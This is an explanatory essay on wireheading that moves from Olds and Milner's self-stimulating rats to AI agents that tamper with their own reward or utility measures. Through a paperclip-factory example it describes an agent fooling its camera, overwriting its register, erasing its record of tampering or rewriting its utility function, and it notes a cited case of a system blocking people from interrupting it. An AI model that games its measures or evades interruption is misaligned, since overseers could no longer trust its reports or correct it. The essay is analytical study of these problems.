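# Wireheading and Utility Functions: Does It Matter How a Utility Function Is Satisfied?

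## Wireheading and the puzzle it poses for a utility maximiser

Wireheading means directly raising one's own reward, or measure of success, without bringing about what it is meant to track. The standard example is a laboratory rat that ignores food and keeps pressing a lever to send current through an electrode in its brain. In artificial intelligence, the term covers a machine that changes the number recording its success by tampering with the sensor, input channel or memory cell.

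This possibility raises a puzzle about any agent that acts to maximise something. Suppose an agent wants only that a certain number be high. It can raise the number through long work in the world, but it may also be able to write a larger number directly into the memory cell. Writing is instant and takes almost no effort, and no amount of work can produce a higher number, because the agent can write the largest value the cell can hold. The puzzle is why the agent would do the work.

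If the argument is right, a machine that is good at getting what it wants will abandon the job people built it to do as soon as it finds the memory cell. A machine that set its number to the maximum and then sat idle would be useless but fairly harmless. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, describes a worse case, in which a powerful system acts to stop anyone from interrupting its wireheading. But the argument depends on its first premise, that the agent wants a number to be high, and it is far from obvious that maximising a utility function means wanting that.

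### Olds and Milner's rats

Late in 1953 the psychologist James Olds, who had recently come to McGill University, began putting electrodes into the brains of rats. Peter Milner, a graduate student there, taught him the surgery. They aimed for the reticular formation, a brainstem region involved in waking and arousal. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), a recollection by one of Olds's former students, Olds placed the electrode in his first rat well forward of the target because he was inexperienced. An X-ray suggested that the tip lay in or near the septal area, a forebrain region, but *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* notes that nobody ever verified the position definitively. The rat died before the tests were over, and the experimenters could not recover its brain.

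*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's 1956 account of his experiment. Olds put a rat in a large box and gave its brain a mild shock whenever it went to corner A. The rat kept going back, then wandered off and fell asleep. The next day it seemed more interested in the corner than before. Olds first took this for curiosity. He then found that he could steer the rat to almost any spot in the box by rewarding each step in the right direction with a small shock. It would also learn to turn right in a T-shaped maze, and later left, if it got a shock for turning that way.

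One of these early tests is similar to the machine case. Olds withheld food from the rat for 24 hours and then put it in the T-maze, with mash at the end of both arms and the current available halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and always stopped there instead of going on to the food.

The experimenters next let the animals control the current themselves. The laboratory had no Skinner box (a cage with a lever that triggers a reward), so Milner built one. The first rat took two to five minutes to learn what the lever did, and then stimulated its own brain about once every five seconds. After half an hour the experimenter cut the current. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. When the experimenter turned the current back on and gave it a single free shock, it started pressing again. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation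 of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports the lever results from a larger number of animals.

Chance pressing cannot explain this. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that with no current a rat would step on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. A rewarding current raised the rate to 200 an hour or more, depending on where the electrode sat: about 200 in the front of the forebrain, often 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, and as many as 7,000 at one site in the midbrain. When rats had to cross an electrified grid to get from one lever to another, well-fed rats tolerated more painful foot shocks to get the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated to reach a meal.

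Later retellings go further, such as AISafety.info's claim that some of the rats pressed the button "until they died of hunger or thirst". Rats did starve themselves in one experiment, but Shizgal, in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, a review of the field, credits that result to a study that Routtenberg and Lindy published in 1965, eleven years after Olds and Milner. In that study, the only food was in the chamber where strong stimulation was also available, and the rats worked for stimulation instead of eating. Constant access to the lever does not by itself kill a rat. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, left one rat with the lever for 20 days, and it must have eaten and drunk to survive that long. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or roughly 840,000 in all, and was still pressing when the experimenters ended the session.

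Only some of the animals pressed the lever without apparent limit. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same pace. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or for all 24. Olds and Milner named the septal area in their title, so the animals in the most famous experiment may have been among the less driven ones. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a review from the psychology department of the University of Michigan, describes the same difference between regions. Animals stimulated near the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while those stimulated around the olfactory cortex usually became sated.

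The common phrase "pleasure centre" also goes beyond the evidence, since an animal can work for something without enjoying it. This distinction between wanting and liking matters more for people.

The rat tells us less about a utility maximiser than its fame suggests, because it could not know about the current until an experimenter had supplied some. Shizgal describes an explanation from machine learning, in which an animal predicts future reward, compares the prediction with the reward that arrives, and uses the difference to correct both the prediction and the behaviour that led to the reward. On this account, the current produces a burst of activity in dopamine neurons that has the same effect as an unexpectedly good result, so the lever comes to look valuable although no food, water or mate has followed. If every shock raised the prediction, however, strong and weak currents should in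 time look equally good. Experienced rats go on choosing the stronger one, and Shizgal thinks a further, inhibitory signal could repair the account. Either way, it explains how a habit forms after the signal has gone wrong. The agent in the puzzle compares its plans before trying any of them, by working out what each would lead to, so it might foresee what pressing the lever would do and leave it alone.

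### The word and its move to machines

Olds called the behaviour self-stimulation. The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, in which characters become addicted to an electric current that a wire carries into the brain's pleasure centre. Writers on AI adopted the word for a machine that does something similar to its own reward, and many now trace it directly to the rats. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard even called Olds and Milner's report "the original wireheading paper".

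Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compared wireheading in rats with wireheading in artificial agents. The rat pushes a bar that sends current along a wire to the reward centre of its brain. A reinforcement learner is a program that learns from a reward number arriving with its observations. If one of its actions can tamper with that number, that action is exactly analogous to pushing the bar. Hibbard added that many possible agents have no reward signal, so somebody has to decide what would count as wireheading for them. AISafety.info offers a looser picture that covers both kinds of agent, in which a counter in the agent's head determines how satisfied it is and something interferes to turn the counter up. There is no agreed way to make this picture precise, and a separate section covers the rival definitions.

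AI writers also use "wireheading" for something a machine might do to people. A powerful system with the goal of making humans happy might drug them or stimulate their brains, and leave out most of what makes a life worth living. The puzzle about utility maximisers concerns the other use of the word, in which an agent turns up its own counter.

### Agents, utility functions and rewards

An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response, such as a person or a program that runs a factory. Here, an agent prefers one outcome to another if it would choose the first when it could have either, whether or not it has feelings.

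A *utility function* represents an agent's preferences by assigning numbers to possibilities. If U is the function and U(A) is greater than U(B), the agent prefers A to B. The possibilities may be states of the world, whole histories, the agent's own observations or the contents of a memory cell. The function's *domain* is the kind of possibility it assigns numbers to.

Agents seldom know exactly what an action will lead to. *Expected utility* deals with this by taking the utility of each possible outcome, multiplying it by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adding up the results:

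EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where a is the action and the sum runs over the outcomes o. Suppose that an agent's utility equals the number of paperclips in existence, and that one setting of a machine gives 1,000 clips with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1. The expected utility of that setting is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0, or 900. An expected-utility maximiser takes it over a setting that gives 800 clips for certain.

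A *reward signal* is a number that an agent receives as part of its input. A reward maximiser tries to make this number as large as possible over time, usually by maximising the sum of its rewards. A utility function is a ranking of possible outcomes, and an agent can have one without ever receiving a reward signal.

The *desideratum* is the state of affairs that someone meant the reward or measure to track. For a thermostat, the measure is the sensor's reading and the desideratum is a warm room. Holding a lit match under the sensor raises the reading but leaves the room cold.

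### The paperclip factory

All the later sections use the example of a factory controlled by an agent. Its maker built it to make paperclips, a stock product in this field, chosen because nobody has strong feelings about them. A camera pointed at the output tray counts the clips, and a memory register stores the count. The register holds only four digits, so the largest number it can store is 9,999.

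The agent has three plans. Under "Build" it runs the machines normally. Under "Screen" it puts a picture of many paperclips in front of the camera. Under "Overwrite" it leaves the camera alone and writes a number it chooses into the register.

| Plan | Paperclips that exist | Camera's count | Number in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Screen | 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
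| Overwrite | 10 | 10 | 9,999 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the agent can carry out any one of the plans, but only one, and that it knows for certain what each would lead to, so expected utility is just utility. Assume also that the plans take equal effort, so that no preference for saving effort affects the choice.

Normally, the number of clips in the tray determines the camera's count, which determines the number in the register. Build preserves both links, so all three figures agree. Screen breaks the first link because the camera counts 5,000 clips that are only a picture, and the register stores that count. Someone who compared the register with the camera would find nothing wrong and would have to check the tray to discover the error. Overwrite breaks the second link. The camera still correctly counts 10, so comparing it with the register would expose the false entry.

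The puzzle's opening argument favours Overwrite because no plan can leave a larger number in the register. This argument mixes two questions. The first is which of the three plans the agent prefers by its own utility function. The answer depends on what that function assigns numbers to, which the example has not yet specified. The function might rank the numbers in the register, or it might rank something else. The second question is which plan the maker wanted. That depends on the maker and the purpose of the factory, and it would stay the same if someone replaced the agent with one that had a different utility function.

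## What a utility function ranks, and when the means can matter

To say what the factory agent's utility function assigns numbers to, it helps to split the function into two steps. Let h be a whole history: everything that happens, inside the factory and outside it, if the agent follows a given plan. Then

U(h) = f(g(h))

Here g takes from the history what the agent ranks, such as the number of clips at the end, and f converts that into a utility. If the agent prefers more clips to fewer, f can return the count unchanged, so 1,000 clips have a utility of 1,000.

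Whatever g leaves out makes no difference to the agent's preferences. Suppose that two histories differ in a great many ways but that g(h₁) = g(h₂). Then f receives the same input both times and returns the same number, so U(h₁) = U(h₂) and the agent is indifferent between the two. The same holds under uncertainty. The agent can group together all the histories that share a value of g and add up their probabilities, which gives

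EU(a) = Σ P(g = x | a) × f(x)

where the sum runs over the possible values x. The plan a enters this sum only through the probabilities it gives to those values. Two plans that give the same probabilities have the same expected utility, however different they are as ways of going about things. (The reverse need not hold. An agent filling an order for 1,000 clips might give 1,000 and 1,200 the same utility.)

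### Three functions for one factory

Suppose first that g gives the number of paperclips. Build scores 1,000, while Screen and Overwrite score 10 each because both leave ten clips in the tray. The agent therefore runs the machines, and it has no preference between the other two plans.

If g instead returns the camera's count, Screen ranks first with 5,000 and Overwrite ranks last, because writing to the register doesn't affect the camera. If g returns the number in the register, Overwrite ranks first with 9,999 and running the machines ranks last.

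All three agents maximise correctly. The agent that ranks clips correctly predicts that Overwrite would put 9,999 in the register. It needs no rule against tampering with the register, just as it needs no rule against repainting the factory, because neither activity makes clips. The argument that a maximiser will tamper with the memory cell is therefore correct about only one of the three agents.

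On an ordinary day, the maker might not be able to tell the three agents apart. If no picture is available and someone has locked the register, each agent can only run the machines or leave them idle, and all three will run them. The agents behave differently only when some available plan would make the three numbers differ.

An agent that ranks outcomes by the number of clips can still use the camera, which may be its only evidence about the tray. But how much it can learn from a count depends on what it knows about how the count was produced. If the agent had put the picture in front of the camera itself, it would expect a count of 5,000 and would still believe there were ten clips.

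### Does the agent have to rank something inside itself?

Some people think that an agent that ranks paperclips is impossible, or is really ranking something else. An agent can base its actions only on what is in its own mind or memory, and the paperclips are not there. So it seems the agent must be choosing between future states of itself.

In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Peter de Blanc (2009) called a utility function perception-determined if it depends only on the signals that a mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain is an example, but the number of living humans is not. He rejected the argument that your utility function must take a state of mind as its input because, given the state of your mind, the outside world has no further influence on what you decide. The argument also concludes that you can only ever choose between experiences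 you anticipate. On this view, someone who would willingly die to save others must expect a burst of satisfaction just before death that outweighs the rest of their life.

De Blanc doubted that a brain could register so much satisfaction in a few moments, though he admitted he had no good reference for this. His main reply was that an agent calculates a plan's expected utility in its own mind, now, from the futures it imagines might follow. An agent that maximises pleasure minus pain looks at the state of its own mind in each imagined future. It could instead look at anything else in that future, such as how many people there are or how many of them have ice cream cones, and its preferences would be just as consistent. The argument he was answering confuses the mind that does the calculating with the future mind, which is one of many things in the futures it imagines.

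Before it acts, the factory agent has predicted that Overwrite would leave ten clips in the tray and 9,999 in the register. Both forecasts are in its memory, but that does not determine which one its choice will depend on.

One reader of the post objected that an agent only ever has sense data and internal state, so it would have to reconstruct the world from its perceptions before it could apply a function to the world. Functions of the world would then be a subset of the functions of perceptions. The premise is right, and it limits how much an agent can know about the tray. (A later section discusses how an agent might do the reconstruction.) But the agent chooses using perceptions it has already received, while Screen corrupts the ones that come afterwards. From what it knows today about pictures and cameras, the agent can work out that Screen leaves ten clips, so it need not rank the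 plan by what the camera will show tomorrow.

Another reader imagined that your best friend is dying and you can have one of two pills. If your friend swallows the first, he recovers, but you will always believe that he died. If you swallow the second, he dies, but you will always believe that he is well and living on another planet, and you will occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him. The reader presumed that you would choose the first pill. Anyone who does ranks the friend's health above their own later beliefs about it. The example relies on what readers expect they would choose, not on data, but de Blanc's point requires only that such a ranking be possible.

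### Three ways for the means to matter

An agent may reject what looks like a way of reaching its goal because it would not actually reach it. The agent that ranks clips refuses Overwrite for this reason, since its own utility function gives Overwrite a score of only 10. An onlooker may mistakenly think that the agent cares how its utility function is satisfied and has declined a high score on principle.

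A means can also have further effects that the agent ranks. Suppose the agent ranks outcomes only by the total number of clips it makes over two months. This month it can make 1,000 clips from wire it buys or 1,000 from wire it steals. Next month it will make another 1,000, unless the supplier has discovered a theft and stopped delivering. If the agent steals, the probability of that is 0.2. Buying gives 2,000 clips. Stealing gives an expected 1,000 + 0.8 × 1,000, or 1,800, so the agent buys, but only because of the risk of discovery. If it could remove that risk by erasing the supplier's records, both plans would give 2,000 clips and it would be indifferent. If stealing then saved enough time to make one more clip, it would steal.

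People's refusals can be ambiguous in the same way. A reader of de Blanc's post proposed asking people whether they would kill someone for $100 if they would then forget it and could never find out. Another reader answered that he would not trust anyone who offered so little to make the consequences go away. His objection is about further effects, so we can't infer from it what he would do if the guarantee were good.

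The means matter for their own sake only when the process is part of what the utility function ranks. Suppose g picks out the number of clips and whether the agent stole the wire, and f gives one point per clip and subtracts 500 for a theft. Then 1,000 clips made from bought wire have a utility of 1,000, while 1,000 identical clips made from stolen wire have a utility of 500, even if nobody learns of the theft. An agent that ranked only the clips would be indifferent between the two.

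Such an agent will steal if theft yields enough extra clips. If stealing yielded 1,600 clips, the utility would be 1,100 and the agent would steal. A penalty of 10,000 would rule out theft in a factory that can never make that many clips, provided the agent knows for certain what each plan leads to. Under uncertainty, the agent would accept a one per cent risk of theft in return for 101 extra clips, because the risk lowers its expected utility by only 100. To refuse every such trade, an agent would have to compare plans by the probability of theft first and use the number of clips only to break ties. Preferences of this kind are called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words. They rank plans consistently, but they violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, and no ordinary real-valued utility function can represent them.

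Writing the process into the utility function prevents wireheading only if the function includes enough of the process. Suppose the maker changes the function of the agent that ranks the number in the register, so that a number counts only if the camera sent it. Overwrite now scores nothing. Build still scores 1,000, but Screen scores 5,000 because the camera did send that count, so the agent puts up the picture. To block Screen too, the maker would have to add a condition on what was in front of the camera, which would make the function close to one that ranks the clips in the tray.

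### Sen on outcomes and how they come about

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished between culmination outcomes and comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is what a person ends up with. A comprehensive outcome also includes how they came to have it, including the act of choosing and who did the choosing. In the notation above, g discards the process in a function over culmination outcomes and keeps it in a function over comprehensive outcomes. Sen argued that maximising, properly formulated, can accommodate preferences about process, but that some regularities in standard models of rational choice will then need significant modification.

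An earlier example of Sen's shows one regularity at stake. In the version retold in Mamou's (2018) *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, a friend invites you to dinner, lets you choose between two desserts and will eat the one you leave. If the choice is between an orange and a big apple, you take the big apple. If it is between an orange and a small apple, you take the orange. If it is between the two apples, you take the small one out of politeness.

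If the options are just pieces of fruit, these choices form a cycle and violate *transitivity*, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. No utility function over fruit could produce them, since the big apple would need a higher number than the orange, the orange a higher number than the small apple, and the small apple a higher number than the big one. If the options are the comprehensive outcomes, there is no cycle. You rank the big apple with an orange left for your friend first, then the orange, then the small apple, and finally the big apple with only the small one left. It also matters who chooses, because you can be polite and still get the big apple if your friend picks it up and hands it to you.

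Sen's second reason for attending to the act of choice is that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. The factory agent does not have this problem, because its utility function already gives every option a number.

### The triviality objection

Redescribing the options made the preferences of Sen's polite dinner guest consistent, but the same method can make anyone's preferences consistent. The philosopher John Broome called this the emptiness problem, and *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) shows how the method works in general. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is the textbook case of inconsistency. If we split A into two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, the cycle disappears. Filipović applies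 this to an investor named Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has strong feelings about certain pairings. Redescribing his options makes his preferences as consistent as the dinner guest's.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah (2018) applies a similar construction to whole patterns of behaviour in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Shah starts from an agent's policy, the rule that gives its action after every possible history. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and an agent that behaves in any other way collects less, so every policy perfectly maximises the function built from it. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks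 the action whose name starts with the letter "A". AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any history of past behaviour is also consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others.

So there is a utility function that gives 1 to Overwrite and 0 to everything else, and there are matching functions for Build and Screen. If we know only that the factory agent maximises some utility function over histories, we can't rule out any plan. We therefore can't conclude that it will wirehead or that it will leave the register alone.

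The objection also raises a problem for the analysis by domain. An agent could object to stolen wire only because its function was allowed to rank whole histories, but allowing this also lets the twitching robot count as a maximiser. One response is to let functions rank only states of the world at a single moment. Shah agrees that this gives the theory more content, but he points out that such functions cannot capture everything of interest. A snapshot of 1,000 clips in a tray may not show whether anyone stole the wire. A richer domain lets an agent care about more, but it also means that simply calling the agent a maximiser rules out less.

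Broome's own solution was to limit how finely options may be described, by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Rudeness to a friend would presumably count as such a difference, but Herb's feelings about pairings of car companies would not. However, applying the rule requires having already decided which preferences are rational, and Filipović shows how soon this becomes difficult. He imagines a man who turns down a mountaineering trip, stays at home and watches a documentary about mountains, which makes him feel silly. To decide whether staying at home and feeling silly is a different outcome from staying at home, one has to know whether the feeling gives him a good reason to prefer one to the other, which is what the rule was supposed to settle. Filipović instead proposes to stop splitting outcomes and accept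 that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains of choice.

Mamou takes a different view of the theory's purpose. He argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem contains everything relevant to the agent, and provides no way to judge whether that description is legitimate. He cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who required a description to leave out no relevant aspect.

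This suggests the best reply in the factory case: what the agent's choices depend on is a matter of fact, and a claim about it can be wrong, so nobody needs to decide which descriptions are rational. Suppose someone claims that the agent ranks the camera's count, and then replaces the picture with a smaller one that yields a count of only 500. If the claim is right, the agent will give up Screen and start running the machines. An agent that ranked the register would have been overwriting it all along and would keep doing so. The function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does makes no such prediction, because one must already know what the agent would do with the smaller picture to write the function down.

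No finite set of tests will identify a single utility function, because someone defending a particular function can always add an exception for each surprising result. But each exception makes the function longer, and after enough of them it is no shorter than a list of what the agent did.

Knowing how the agent works inside would help more than watching it. Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to pursue recognisable goals most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. He also treats wireheading as a problem with agents that maximise the sum of their rewards, however those rewards come about, and not with utility maximisers in general. This fits the analysis by domain, since g picks out the rewards for such an agent.

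However, a simple utility function may not rank what its maker cares about. Of the three functions in the factory, the one that selects Overwrite is probably the easiest to write, because a programmer can refer to the number in the register by giving its address in memory. To refer to the number of paperclips, the programmer has to specify what a paperclip is and how the agent should estimate how many there are.

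## Judging the future by present or by later utility

Suppose the maker has written a function that ranks futures by their number of paperclips. What the agent does still depends on which of two ways it uses the function. An agent *evaluating by the current function* predicts what each plan would lead to and scores that future with the function it has now. An agent *evaluating by the later reading* predicts what number its evaluator will show after each plan and picks the plan with the highest number. The two procedures usually choose the same plan, but they can differ when a plan would change the agent's beliefs or the function itself.

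### Two ways to consult one function

*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, a short post on LessWrong, describes a program with a routine called CalculateUtility, which works out the utility of the world from what the program currently knows. The program has two options. Option A leads to a world worth uTA but leaves the program with the false belief that the world is worth uFA. Option B leads to a world that really is worth uB, where

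uTA < uB < uFA

If the program chooses the action after which CalculateUtility will return the highest value, it expects uFA from A and uB from B, so it takes A and ends up in the worse world. If it uses its present calculation to score the world each action would lead to, A gets uTA and B gets uB, so it takes B. It still predicts that A would produce a false belief, but this doesn't affect the score.

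The factory agent can create its own option A by putting the picture in front of the camera and then erasing its record of having done so. It would then trust the camera and believe that there were 5,000 clips. The post mentions another way to get a high reading, which is to modify CalculateUtility itself. Call this plan "Rewrite": the agent leaves ten clips in the tray and replaces its utility function with one that returns 9,999 for anything. (Overwrite changed only the register, which this agent does not rank.)

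| Plan | Paperclips that exist | Score by the current function | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Screen, then erase the record | 10 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Rewrite | 10 | 10 | 9,999 |

An agent that judges the future by its current utility function U maximises the expected value of U(h), where h is a history. An agent that judges it by later utility instead maximises the expected value of R(h), the number its evaluator would output at the end of h. R(h) depends on the agent's utility function and beliefs at that point.

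R is a function of histories, so an agent that maximises it fits the scheme of the previous section, with a g that picks out a future reading inside the agent. The maker could easily miss this, because the line of code that defines utility counts paperclips in both agents. The difference is in the planning code that calls it.

### Can a program predict that it will be fooled?

One commenter on the post denied that a program could draw this distinction. A program with an ordinary knowledge base believes a statement if the knowledge base contains it, and has no separate way to represent that the statement is true. If the program's goal is for a certain statement to hold, then anything that writes the statement into the knowledge base achieves the goal. The commenter also argued that a rational agent could not detect option A, because it would have to infer both that A leads to uTA and that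 A leads to uFA.

Another commenter replied that the agent instead needs to believe that A leads to uTA and that A will cause its future self to believe it led to uFA. These beliefs are compatible. The commenter cited Löb's theorem, which concerns formal systems that can express claims about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable here, then P", the theorem implies that it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore can't prove this principle for every P, because it would then prove every statement, including false ones. The commenter concluded that an agent that believes something can also believe that it believes it, but that an agent may believe that it believes something without actually believing it.

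The first commenter replied that this was a philosophical argument about people, while the original claim was about programs. They asked for an example of an AI that predicts it will be fooled but has not left a known error in its own reasoning uncorrected.

Screen followed by an erased record is such a case. The agent reasons correctly now and will reason correctly later, but its later evidence will lack one important fact. Today it can store two predictions, that the tray will contain ten clips and that its knowledge base will contain the statement "the tray contains 5,000 clips". These don't contradict each other, because one is about the tray and the other is about the knowledge base. This case doesn't need Löb's theorem, since the later agent simply knows less, but the theorem does rule out a general rule for inferring "this is true" from "I will believe this". The objection is correct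 about one kind of program, which evaluates by the later reading because its goal is for its future knowledge base to contain a certain statement.

### Why an agent would keep its utility function

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to develop certain drives, including a drive to preserve their goals, unless something counteracts them. He gave a short version of the argument for goal preservation in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk. A more efficient algorithm will help an agent for the rest of its existence, but a small change to its goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, for just as long. Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion and would then work against its original goal.

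The best-known illustration is about a person. *Preference stability*, a LessWrong article, tells of someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. The argument that he will refuse has four premises:

1. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered.
2. He knows that the pill would make him want to kill.
3. He expects that if he wanted to kill, he would do it, and more people would be murdered.
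4. He judges that future by what he wants now.

Without the second premise, Gandhi might swallow the pill by mistake. *Preference stability* makes a similar allowance for less advanced agents, which might like to improve themselves while keeping their preferences but may not understand which changes would do so. If the third premise were false, because Gandhi was going to spend the rest of his life alone on an island, the pill would cause no deaths and this argument would give him no reason to refuse it. The fourth premise is at issue here. If Gandhi chose whatever would best satisfy the preferences he had afterwards, he might well take the pill, provided victims were easy to find.

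The same reasoning applies to the paperclip case. An agent that stops wanting paperclips will make fewer of them, so an agent that wants them now will refuse the change. It refuses Rewrite for the same reason it refuses Screen, without needing a separate desire to remain the same agent.

Some changes in what people care about are unlike Gandhi's pill. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs* considers people with untreated pollen allergies, who have to care about pollen because it makes them sneeze. They would presumably welcome a drug that let them stop caring. The drug removes their reason to avoid pollen, and they always wanted to think and breathe without sneezing. It leaves f and g the same and changes only the best plan.

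An agent may even want to replace the function itself. Omohundro gave three exceptions, all of which arise because the function is physically stored somewhere:

- A function might be about itself. If an agent's utility is the total future time during which its stored function has the value zero, the best plan is to change the stored function.
- The function might take up a lot of storage, so that an agent would gain by deleting parts it never expected to use.
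- Other agents might be able to read the function and respond to it. An agent could add a term that values retribution, even at a cost to itself, and show this to a potential attacker as a deterrent.

Omohundro thought the first two cases unlikely in practice and found the deterrence case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, more interesting. Suppose that a thief will take 400 of the factory's 1,000 clips unless the thief can see that the agent values revenge. The agent will have 600 clips if it keeps its present utility function, but all 1,000 if it credibly adds a value for revenge. Replacing the function therefore produces a better outcome as measured by the *current* function. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might accept a partial change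 of goals to avoid destruction.

So an agent that judges the future by its current utility function takes whatever action scores highest under that function. This usually means keeping the function, but not always.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced the Simpleton Gambit in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*. In this deal, an agent gets maximal utility from now on if it agrees to become a simpleton that takes the same default action at every future step. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry concludes that a utility-maximising agent would accept, because the deal gives the highest possible utility. But the deal may score highly only by the utility function the agent will have afterwards, not by its current one, in which case the conclusion does not follow.

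Anja Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, separated three ways of scoring such a deal. Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, was working on a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises its reward. Heinisch's version had a utility function in place of the reward, and the function could change from one step to the next. Write uᵢ for the function in place at step i and hᵢ for the history up to that step. From step k to a final step m, the three agents maximise these sums:

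Agent 1: Σ uₖ(hᵢ)

Agent 2: Σ uᵢ(hᵢ)

Agent 3: Σ uₘ(hᵢ)

Agent 1 scores every step by the utility function it has now. Agent 2 scores every step by the function it has at that step. Agent 3 scores every step by the function it will have at the end.

To see how they differ, suppose an agent gets 0.6 per step if it refuses the deal. If it accepts, its current function assigns the resulting future 0.1 per step, while the new function assigns it 1. The change takes effect after the first step, so the old function still applies during that step.

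| Agent | Refuse, five steps | Accept, five steps | Refuse, two steps | Accept, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent 2 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Agent 3 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Agent 1 refuses the deal whether there are five steps or two, and Agent 3 accepts it either way. Agent 2 accepts over five steps, where it gets 0.1 + 4 × 1 = 4.1, but refuses over two, where it gets only 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The deal lowers Agent 2's utility by 0.5 in the first step and raises it by 0.4 in each later one, so Agent 2 gains overall if there are at least three steps. Agent 2 gives weight to its present function, but only for the steps during which it will still have that function.

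Heinisch rejected Agent 1 because it would plan for future opportunities that it predictably wouldn't take, and Agent 3 because it would wirehead whenever it could. That left Agent 2, whose choices Heinisch compared to those of people who sometimes prefer maximal bliss to keeping their power to shape the future. Heinisch invited readers to find flaws in Agent 2, and one replied that it would try to acquire big, easily satisfied utility functions whenever it could influence which function it would have. Heinisch agreed that Agent 2 would probably wirehead when offered the gambit, though this depended heavily on how many steps were left.

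Another commenter claimed that every physical agent ends up maximising some internal measure, whatever its equations look like. The section on whether the utility function is outside the agent covers this claim.

### Predicting a later self with different goals

Agent 1 scores the future by its current function, but it also wrongly assumes that it will keep *choosing* by that function. It refuses the gambit above only because the deal is set in the example to be worth 0.1 a step by its current function. If it imagined acting freely after accepting, it would expect 0.6 a step either way and have no reason to refuse. Heinisch acknowledged this in the comments, writing that the two futures would look very similar to Agent 1.

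A commenter proposed a simple game to illustrate the problem. The agent sends A or B at each of two steps. Between the steps, a program predictably replaces the agent's payoff table with another.

| Moves | Original payoff | Payoff after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 starts with A because it expects to send A again and collect 10. At the second step, however, it has the new table and sends B, which leads to an outcome worth −1 by the original table. An agent that foresees this will reason backwards. Its later self will send B whatever it does first, so by its current table, starting with A is worth −1 and starting with B is worth 1. It therefore starts with B and gives up the outcome worth 10, which would require its later self to send A.

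A different commenter proposed a general rule for such an agent, which became known in the thread as Agent 4. It predicts its later choices using the utility functions it will have then, but scores the results using the one it has now. Agent 4 refuses the Simpleton Gambit and avoids Agent 1's mistake in the game. The commenter pictured it as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function, playing a game against each other. Heinisch first thought the proposal was equivalent to Agent 2, then helped correct the equations and wrote of the result, "I am not sure what to do with it, but I like it."

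### What Hibbard and Everitt proved

Bill Hibbard had already offered a proof that agents will not alter their utility functions. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, described an agent whose policy, π, returns both an action and the policy to use next. The value of a policy after history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

where a′ is the action, π′ is the next policy and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The value after an action is an average over the observations that might follow. Hibbard's agent, π*, always picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value.

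The proof is by contradiction. Suppose switching to some other policy were strictly better than keeping π*. Then, for at least one possible next observation, the other policy would be worth more than π* from that point on. Both values include the same utility for the history so far, and both discount what follows by the same γ. Once we cancel those shared parts, the other policy must make a better next choice than π*. But π* makes the best available choice by definition, so no such policy can exist.

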